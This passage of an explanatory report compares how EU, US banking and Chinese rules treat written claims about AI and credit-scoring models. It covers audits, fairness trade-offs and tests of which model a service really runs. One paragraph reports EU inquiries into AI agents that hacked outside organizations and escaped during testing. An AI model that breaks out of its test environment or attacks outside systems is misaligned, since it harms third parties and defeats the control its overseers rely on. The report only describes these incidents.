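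Signatories agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years and to answer customers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The Code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require it.

The form also includes evidence of a model's authenticity, where available. For a downloadable model, this could be a hash, a code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. For an online service, it could be just the web address, which the bank could use to reach model X but not to check whether the seller was still running version 3.

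### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which developers measure computing power. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to do four more things:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
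- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

For models in this group, the technical documentation also covers the provider's evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and how the provider adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. If model X belongs to this group, the seller's file might contain test results on harmful requests, but those results would cover the model as the seller tested it, not the bank's finished chat.

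Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model. This comes closest to a Chinese filing, but the provider does not have to wait for approval.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Before August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only talk to providers of general-purpose models. Since then, it has been able to demand documents and information from them. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an online interface or other means, including source code. It can also require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk.

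WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

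The amendment gave the AI Office additional responsibility for many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office can inspect these companies' premises, copy their records and question their staff. High-risk systems that banks provide in connection with their financial services are an exception, so the financial supervisor would remain in charge of the scoring model while the AI Office supervised the seller of model X.

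Before its new powers took effect, the European Commission said that technical discussions with providers would remain its "first tool of choice". It has limited staff for closer inspection. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

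Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. She confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no questions about security because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. These requests covered:

- how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI
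- how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required public summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.

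In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations during the summer. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU.

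*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these two requests to October, and it is unclear how they relate to the August requests. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

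Neither company's reply appears to be public. In early December the Commission said only that it was assessing both, while Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

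## The United States: internal challenge of bank models

In the United States, the first critical reader of a bank's model file is usually a colleague whose job is to find faults. Bank examiners from the supervisory agencies may read it later. The agencies do not ask the bank to publish the file or to submit it before using the model.

This arrangement goes back to SR 11-7, the guidance that the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which keeps the main ideas but is shorter and much less demanding for banks.

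### Models and the inventory

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, as long as the output was a number. The lending assistant's scoring model clearly qualifies. Its chat fits poorly because it produces text, but the agencies added in a footnote that qualitative methods outside the definition should also have rigorous controls.

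A model could cause harm because it contained errors or because someone misused it. A sound model of mortgage borrowers, for example, may mislead a bank that applies it to credit cards. The agencies therefore wanted each bank to keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired, with entries covering:

- the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions
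- its inputs, where they come from, and its outputs
- whether it works properly, when the bank last updated it, and any exceptions to bank policy
- the people responsible for developing and validating it
- the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid

One person or unit had to maintain the list of models for the whole bank, partly to show which models shared data or fed into one another. A variant of a model got its own entry if it needed separate validation.

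Each entry had a full file behind it, detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it. The developers explained the mathematics and the data, including any substitutes they used for data they lacked. The validators added a report on what they had reviewed and where the model might fail. A bank's file therefore contained criticism as well as the developers' account, while a model card normally contains only the developers' account.

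### Validation in three parts

In the first part of validation, reviewers evaluate the model's "conceptual soundness", or whether its design makes sense. They read the developers' evidence, compare other possible methods and check whether the data resemble the bank's customers. At the bank with the lending assistant, reviewers might point out that the 1.2 million loan files cover only people who received loans and so contain little information about applicants the bank turned down.

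Reviewers also change the inputs slightly. If a small rise in an applicant's income causes a large jump in the score, the model may be unstable. They test extreme values to help find the limits within which the model works.

The second part, ongoing monitoring, begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff verify that the incoming data are accurate and that nobody can alter the code without approval. They also compare the model with a benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau. A difference does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction, and the agencies warned banks against being too reassured by a close match.

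Monitoring includes tracking overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often mean the model needs revision. If a person really reviews every credit refusal at the bank, the override records should show how often reviewers disagree with the model's output.

The third part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model. Suppose the scoring model predicted that 3% of 10,000 new loans would default within a year. If defaults were independent, the number should fall between about 267 and 333 in 95% of such tests. A count of 390 would warrant investigation. But defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the reasonable range is wider and the result is harder to interpret.

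The bank's AUC of 0.81 may come from testing the model on data set aside during training, as developers often do, rather than from a back-test. The agencies considered such tests important but no substitute for back-testing. A test on set-aside loans from 2015 to 2024 doesn't show how well the model predicts defaults among the borrowers of 2025. For forecasts that take many years to check, the agencies also wanted early warning measures, which for loans could include missed payments in the first few months.

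If validation found significant deficiencies, a bank was not supposed to use the model until it had fixed them, except under very tight constraints. Banks were also supposed to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes.

### Effective challenge

The agencies' "guiding principle" for all this work was effective challenge, the informed and objective criticism that depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

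The agencies wanted reviewers to have the right incentives, so they wanted people who neither built nor used the model, and suggested tying reviewers' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their criticism. Developers could run some of the tests, but an independent person had to review that work critically and do additional work.

Competence means knowing the business as well as the mathematics. A statistician who has never worked on consumer loans may miss a change in lending policy that makes old data misleading.

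Influence comes from formal authority, rank and support from senior management. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or stop using it in some way. This test is useful because a bank can easily create a validation department on paper, but a record of models changed at the reviewers' insistence is harder to produce if nobody listens to them.

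The agencies did not expect a model's users to criticize it enough. Users tend to question results that hurt their business and accept those that help it. A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people.

Internal auditors check the validators' work. They assess whether the model inventory is complete, whether validation happened on time and whether the validators had an incentive to report problems. But developers, validators and auditors all work for the same bank, and the system did not prevent large failures such as JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012.

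Examiners provide the outside check. SR 11-7 was called guidance but had considerable force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

### What changed in April 2026

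SR 26-2 retains effective challenge and all three parts of validation. It differs from the older guidance in these respects:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods in general | "Complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and most rule-based software |
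| Harm | Financial loss, poor decisions or damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one, with suggested contents | Keeping one is common industry practice |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Where validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data | Also where the business need is urgent |
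| Reviewers | Independence, supported by pay and performance ratings | Enough independence to stay objective |

Smaller banks may still need the guidance if they have many complex models or activities unusual for a community bank. In 2025, the OCC had already loosened one requirement for those banks by stating that its guidance did not require annual validation.

The narrower definition of harm matters to loan applicants because, if the scoring model wrongly refuses thousands of good customers, they may lose much more than the bank does. The Federal Reserve Board had already dropped reputational risk from its examination programs in June 2025, according to a note on its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7.

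The section on documentation shrank to two sentences. In 2011 the agencies wrote that model risk management "will be ineffective" without adequate documentation. Now the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that documentation "helps to support" it, for example by keeping operations going and tracking recommendations. They no longer say that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it from its documentation, or that banks should reward staff for documenting models well.

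Some documentation duties remain elsewhere in the text. Validators should document the main design choices, assumptions and data selection, and a bank that customizes a vendor's model should document and justify its adjustments. Banks could still produce the same file as before, but a careless bank has much more room to argue that a thin file is adequate.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, attributes it to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modeling. The agencies argue that practices that work at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which had included an appendix on legal compliance.

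Banks had asked for such changes. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI and to take a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach". A supporter of SR 26-2 argues in the American Banker article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognizes the risk of not using models.

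### Criticism only for serious harm

The agencies also state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. Under either wording, an examiner needs some other reason to criticize a bank that has ignored the guidance.

A footnote lists two exceptions. The agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an "unsafe or unsound practice", the phrase in banking law that allows supervisors to take enforcement action. They could therefore act against a bank whose scoring model illegally discriminated, even if the bank's finances were sound.

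In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed the second ground. Their rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), gave "unsafe or unsound practice" its first binding definition in a regulation. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already caused harm or be likely, if it continues, to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on November 2.

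The OCC and FDIC rule redefining "unsafe or unsound practices" also sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct a problem. The OCC said examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

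A poor model file is unlikely to cause a bank much trouble by itself, because examiners would probably have to connect it to a serious financial danger. That is difficult when the file omits the information they would need to assess the danger. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

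### Bought models

Under both versions of the guidance, a bank that buys a model remains responsible for validating it, even if the vendor withholds the code or data. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to validate their own use of these models and to find out what data the vendor had used and whether it was representative of their customers.

Suppose the bank had bought its scoring model from a vendor. Its validators could run the model on past borrowers whose repayment history the bank knows, calculate the AUC themselves and see how the score responds when they change one input at a time. They could not inspect the vendor's training data for errors. If some of the past borrowers were also in that data, for example because the bank had once shared its records with the vendor, the AUC would overstate how well the model performs on new borrowers, and the validators might not find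 out.

The 2011 guidance also told banks to keep as much in-house knowledge of a vendor's model as possible and to plan for the vendor closing or the contract ending. SR 26-2 is less demanding. It describes understanding the design, data and performance of a vendor's model as "sound practice", and no longer tells banks to require test results and a statement of the model's limits from the vendor.

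Confidentiality is a further obstacle because an examiner may ask a question that only the vendor can answer. The Consumer Bankers Association asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with vendors when a full reply requires it. The agencies are also revising their separate guidance on suppliers, and in November 2026 they extended the public comment period on a draft (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

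### The chat falls outside the guidance

If the bank has more than $30 billion in assets, SR 26-2 covers its scoring model. The chat and model X fall outside it because they are generative AI. The agencies also excluded agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

In practice, the boundary is less clear because the chat takes applications and passes the details to the scoring model. If it records a monthly income as a yearly one, the scoring model will produce a bad estimate. Input quality is part of model risk under SR 26-2, so validators have good reason to test how accurately the chat records applications, even though no one has to validate the chat itself.

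The critic in American Banker agrees that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models and was slowing their careful use, but objects that the agencies removed it without supplying a replacement. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its AI and who challenges it. The critic also worries that one agent's error can become another's input, and argues that SR 11-7 dealt only with individual models. This overstates the gap, since SR 11-7, issued in 2011, included guidance on considering interactions among models, as does SR 26-2, though neither was written with agents in mind.

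Others think the gap is smaller. The supporter of SR 26-2 in American Banker argues that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also says examiners already have usable tools. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal regulators.

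In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Such a request invites public comment and may lead to new guidance. The agencies issued a similar one in March 2021 (*Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning*, ABA Banking Journal, 2021).

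By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations anyway, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

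The OCC followed on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the federal government's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order that autumn. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems and lists customer service as one of their uses, so it would apply to the chat if the OCC supervised the bank.

The OCC suggests judging a system by the damage it could do rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may record what a system should and should not do, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must step in.

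For the lending assistant, that record might state that the chat can explain loans and collect applications but cannot approve or refuse them. The bank could then test whether customers can get the chat to promise a loan. But the framework leaves the choice to the bank. It describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations.

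### The three regimes compared

The table sets the bank guidance beside the Chinese and European rules. The US column describes SR 26-2 and, for false statements, general law.

| | China | European Union | United States (banks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people | Placing a general-purpose model on the market, or, from December 2027, releasing a high-risk system | Using a complex quantitative model, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets |
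| Author | The company offering the service | The provider | The bank's developers and validators |
| Main reader | The internet regulator | Authorities on request; business customers get a shorter document on general-purpose models | Validation staff, then internal auditors and examiners |
| Outside test before use | Yes, for generative AI services that need a full filing | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | None; bank staff normally validate the model first |
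| Publicity | Short entries on algorithms and lists of approved AI services | A database of high-risk systems and summaries of training content for general-purpose models | None |
| Penalty for a false statement | No publicly reported case | For false information given to authorities, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover; for general-purpose models, up to €15 million or 3% | None in the guidance, but deceiving federal examiners can be a crime |

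## What makes a claim checkable or unfalsifiable

The Chinese, European and American rules all produce written claims, but a claim is useful as evidence only if there is a way to find out if it is wrong. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged AI developers to make "verifiable claims", which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". They complained that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed its own ethics principles, and that claims about AI development were "often too vague to be assessed".

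A claim is checkable if someone other than its author can run a procedure whose result would probably differ if the claim were false. The bank's reported AUC of 0.81 is checkable because a validator with the loan files can recompute it. If the true value were 0.70, the validator would very likely get something close to 0.70.

Some apparent checks fail this test. For example, anyone can ask the bank's chat which model it runs on, but the answer could be the same whether the claim was true or false, because a bank that had switched to a cheaper model could instruct the chat to keep answering "model X".

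The test includes the word "probably" because few checks settle a question for certain. Brundage and colleagues also wanted evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, rather than mathematical proof.

### Four grades of claim

Claims fall into four grades, depending on what the procedure requires:

1. Anyone with black-box access can check the claim.
2. Only someone with inside access can check it, for example to the model's weights, code or test data, or to the servers it runs on.
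3. A checker has to rely on records that the author made, usually because the claim concerns past events inside the company.
4. Nobody can check the claim as worded.

If several procedures could check a claim, the claim gets the grade of the one that needs the least access. Author-made records rank below inside access because an author who wants to deceive can write false ones. A checker can look for gaps and contradictions in the records, or compare them with a supplier's invoices, but may still miss a careful forgery.

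Many claims are hard to check but still falsifiable. A claim is unfalsifiable if even a reader with unlimited money, time and access could obtain no result that would count against it. Checking a claim about the computing power used to train model X by repeating the training may be extremely expensive, but the result could still contradict the claim. The bank may keep its AUC secret from applicants, but its validators can recompute it. A claim in a file that no official has opened is unchecked, which doesn't make it unfalsifiable.

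*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scale to audits of the leading AI companies, proposing four "AI Assurance Levels." At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a good audit today therefore leaves some claims dependent on the company's own records. More access would help auditors check those claims, but not a claim whose wording is compatible with any finding.

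### How a claim escapes testing

Vague wording in a self-description often comes from the rules, because a company that must show it meets a requirement can repeat the requirement's wording.

Many requirements have no threshold. The AI Act calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the Federal Reserve wants banks to adopt practices that are "appropriate and effective". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to "take effective measures to prevent discrimination". If the bank wrote only that its model's accuracy was appropriate, that claim would fit an AUC of 0.81, 0.71 or 0.61 equally well.

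A claim with a number can still omit the people or conditions it applies to. The European Union's *Annex IV* calls for "the overall expected level of accuracy", although it also calls for accuracy on specific groups. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to test whether a model was "performing as intended", but a bank can say that it is without specifying for whom. China's 95% threshold for refusals applies to questions the company writes itself.

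*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in 1,000 users had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would also be right 99.8% of the time.

The choice of prompts can change whether a chatbot passes a fairness audit. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had one small language model write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, then counted stereotyped words. The rate for the worst-affected group was 4% when the prompts asked for a memo from a personnel department and 23% when they asked the model to continue a story. An auditor who flagged anything above 5% would have passed the model on the memos and failed it on the stories. The researchers propose a "Fairness Card" that discloses, among other things,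 the prompts, the groups compared, the scoring method and how refusals were treated.

Other claims depend on an undefined term. Annex IV requires the provider to report how it measured "potentially discriminatory impacts" but does not define which impacts are discriminatory. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in a translation by AppInChina, require prominent content to be "in line with the mainstream value orientation". The 2026 US guidance does not define when a quantitative method is "complex", so a bank with a borderline model can defend calling it complex or not.

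Statements of intention are harder to recognize as unfalsifiable because they sound like commitments. Five of the six sample claims that Brundage and colleagues listed in 2020 were promises, including one not to create or sell AI systems "intended to cause harm". A harmful product would not prove that promise broken, since the company could say it never intended the harm.

All three regimes invite statements of this kind. Annex IV calls for a description of what a system is "designed to optimise for", the Federal Reserve recommends "a clear statement of purpose", and China encourages platforms to "optimize the transparency and interpretability" of their ranking rules. Readers need to know a model's purpose, but a statement of purpose doesn't show whether the model achieves it. A promise becomes checkable when it specifies an action and when it will happen, such as comparing predicted and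 actual defaults every quarter.

The phrase "we found no evidence of" is of little use unless the author describes the search. The three regimes allow the phrase, though none prescribes it. Annex IV asks for "foreseeable unintended outcomes", so a provider can list very few and later call any other harm unforeseeable. The Federal Reserve notes that validation "may identify material errors", and a validator who tested very little may truthfully report finding none. The 2011 guidance warned that statistical tests often "cannot unambiguously reject false hypotheses".

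Suppose the bank's chat gives a discriminatory answer to 3% of questions. A tester who asks 50 questions has about a 22% chance of seeing no such answer, while a tester who asks 500 has almost no chance of missing them all. If the first tester sees none, the bank can write "we found no evidence of discrimination" without mentioning that the test had only 50 questions. The Chinese standard is better here because it requires at least 1,000 questions. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues observed that public information about AI companies rarely gives the exact test conditions or shows whether anyone "softened or withheld" negative findings.

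### The bank's seven sentences

The bank's description of its lending assistant contains claims of every grade:

| Claim | What a checker needs | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chat runs on model X, version 3, unaltered | Inside access, probably at the seller | Users see only the answers |
| 2. The bank trained the scoring model on 1.2 million of its own loan files | The bank's records | The files still exist, but the training is over |
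| 3. The scoring model has an AUC of 0.81 | Inside access | It does not say which borrowers were in the test |
| 4. The scoring model does not discriminate | Not checkable as worded | Undefined term |
| 5. The chat refuses 95% of harmful requests | Black-box access | It does not say which requests |
| 6. A person reviews every refusal of credit | The bank's records | "Reviews" could mean a single click |
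| 7. The bank has taken appropriate measures to reduce risk | Not checkable as worded | No threshold and no list of measures |

Some of these grades are approximate. If an outsider found that the chat refused only 40% of plainly harmful requests, the fifth claim would be hard to defend, but the bank could blame a result of 90% on the outsider's choice of requests. The sixth claim is easier to disprove than most claims that depend on records, because a single unreviewed rejection makes it false. An applicant who is turned down two seconds after applying at midnight already has reason to doubt it.

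The fourth and seventh claims do rule out extreme cases. A bank that had taken no measures could not truthfully claim to have taken appropriate ones, and a model that deducted points because an applicant was a woman would discriminate under almost any definition. In less extreme cases, the bank can defend both claims whatever a tester finds.

### Conflicting meanings of "does not discriminate"

Suppose the bank runs its scoring model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. The bank knows who repaid. The model flags the borrowers it would have refused.

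| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and defaulted | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged but repaid | 120 | 60 |
| Share of flagged borrowers who defaulted | 50% | 50% |
| Share of defaulters the model missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 15% | 6.7% |
| Share of all borrowers flagged | 24% | 12% |

The bank can say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since half of the flagged borrowers in each group defaulted. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity. A critic can say that reliable borrowers in group A were wrongly flagged at more than twice the rate of those in the other group. The model therefore lacks error rate balance, which requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in both groups. It also lacks statistical parity, which requires it to flag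 the same share of each group.

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the model becomes perfect. Chouldechova gives an equation that connects the quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that defaults, PPV is the share of flagged borrowers who default, FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR is the share of repayers it wrongly flags. The equation gives an FPR of 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.067 for group B. If the groups default at different rates but have the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs must differ.

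The bank could instead make both of group B's error rates match group A's. The model would then flag 60 defaulters and 135 repayers in group B. Only 31% of those flagged would be defaulters, against 50% in group A, so a flag would no longer indicate the same risk of default in both groups.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups (predictive parity). Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with predictive parity could not also have equal error rates.

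Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions, which in lending would be:

- calibration within each group, so that of the people given a 20% risk, about 20% default
- the same average score for defaulters in both groups
- the same average score for repayers in both groups

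Let y be the average estimated risk of the defaulters and x that of the repayers. Calibration makes a group's average estimate equal to its actual default rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Solving for x gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). In the example, x must equal 0.25 × (1 − y) for group A and 0.111 × (1 − y) for group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model predicts every default perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal default rates.

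Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human loan officers as well as to software. Removing the applicant's group from the model's inputs does not avoid the result, because the scoring rule in their proof does not use the group.

The bank can therefore defend "does not discriminate" with one measure while a critic attacks it with another. The claim becomes testable once the bank names the measure, the groups and the largest gap it would accept.

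### Vague terms in law

Lawmakers often use vague terms on purpose. EU product law states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical details to standards, which experts can revise as technology changes. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank paper, identifies the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty in applying it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agree that uniform thresholds could not work. An AI system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups, for example, should outperform dermatologists, while a less accurate one may be good enough to assist a family doctor.

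Vague duties can also become more specific over time. In 2024, China added test question counts and pass marks to its 2023 duty to prevent discrimination, though only for discriminatory content. The European Commission reviews each standard written for the AI Act and may then list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes that a company following a listed standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. Courts can settle any remaining disputes.

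Until then, a claim of "appropriate" accuracy can't be checked. In April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that explained the term. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists a 2026 standard on quality management as published but the one on risk management as still in development. Courts will have few occasions to interpret the accuracy rule before it starts to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. The planned accuracy standard will probably explain how to choose and document metrics but still leave providers to decide how many errors are acceptable.

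Vague terms are easier to justify in laws than in self-descriptions. A legislator writes for thousands of products, while the bank knows its own model and customers and can decide at what AUC it would stop using the model. The bank can also support a broad claim with narrower ones. Brundage and colleagues (2020) describe the "assurance cases" common in aviation and the nuclear industry, in which engineers state a general claim, such as that a power plant is safe, and set out the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. If the bank did the same for its "appropriate measures", a regulator would know what those measures were, though it might still find them inadequate.

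## Claims about which model is running

Every other claim about the chat in the bank's description depends on the first sentence, "The chat runs on model X, version 3, unaltered". If the seller has switched to a cheaper model since the bank ran its tests, the 95% refusal rate was measured on a model that customers no longer use.

Sellers have ordinary reasons to switch models. Large models are expensive to run, and many customers would not notice a smaller one. Quantization, a form of compression, saves money by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but not identically. A seller may also send requests to another version when its servers are busy, without intending to deceive anyone.

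Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set up the question as a hypothesis test. A language model usually has many possible answers to a prompt, each with its own probability. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the promised model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the model in service does. The tester starts from the assumption that the seller is honest:

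Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x

The alternative hypothesis is that the two differ for at least one prompt. A tester can err by accusing an honest seller or by missing a real difference. The test's power is the chance that it catches a real difference.

The hypothesis is about the model's behavior, not its files. The right model would fail the test if its settings were wrong, and a different model would pass if it gave the same answers with the same probabilities.

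### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model that they trust. They then measure the distance between the two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two answers from the service, E is an average, and k measures how similar two answers are. If both sides run the same model, two answers from different sides are on average as similar as two from the same side, and the MMD is zero. For k, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). They compare only answers to the same prompt and average the results over all prompts.

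Suppose the prompt is "Name two fruits" and the tester collects four answers from each side:

| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trusted copy | apple pear, apple pear, apple pear, apple plum |
| Seller's service | grape pear, grape pear, grape pear, grape plum |

A pair of answers scores one point for each matching word. The trusted copy's answers form six pairs, three with 2 points and three with 1, so their average is 1.5. The service's answers also average 1.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each source, none match on the first word and 10 match on the second, so their average is 0.625. The MMD is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

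A permutation test shows whether 1.75 is too large to be a coincidence. If both sides ran the same model, it would not matter which answer came from which side. The tester therefore recalculates the MMD for each of the 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 1.75, and the next-highest value is about 0.58. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the models differ. With more answers there are too many divisions to try, so testers use a random sample of them.

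In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked (altered to put a hidden statistical mark in their text). When it compared characters instead of tokens, which is harder, the test detected every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

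In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Llama models that Meta had released for download. No test cost more than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's own files. Some differed as much as another developer's model does from Llama, although a difference does not always mean worse answers. Only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that would alter a model's outputs. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

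### Smaller differences and other tests

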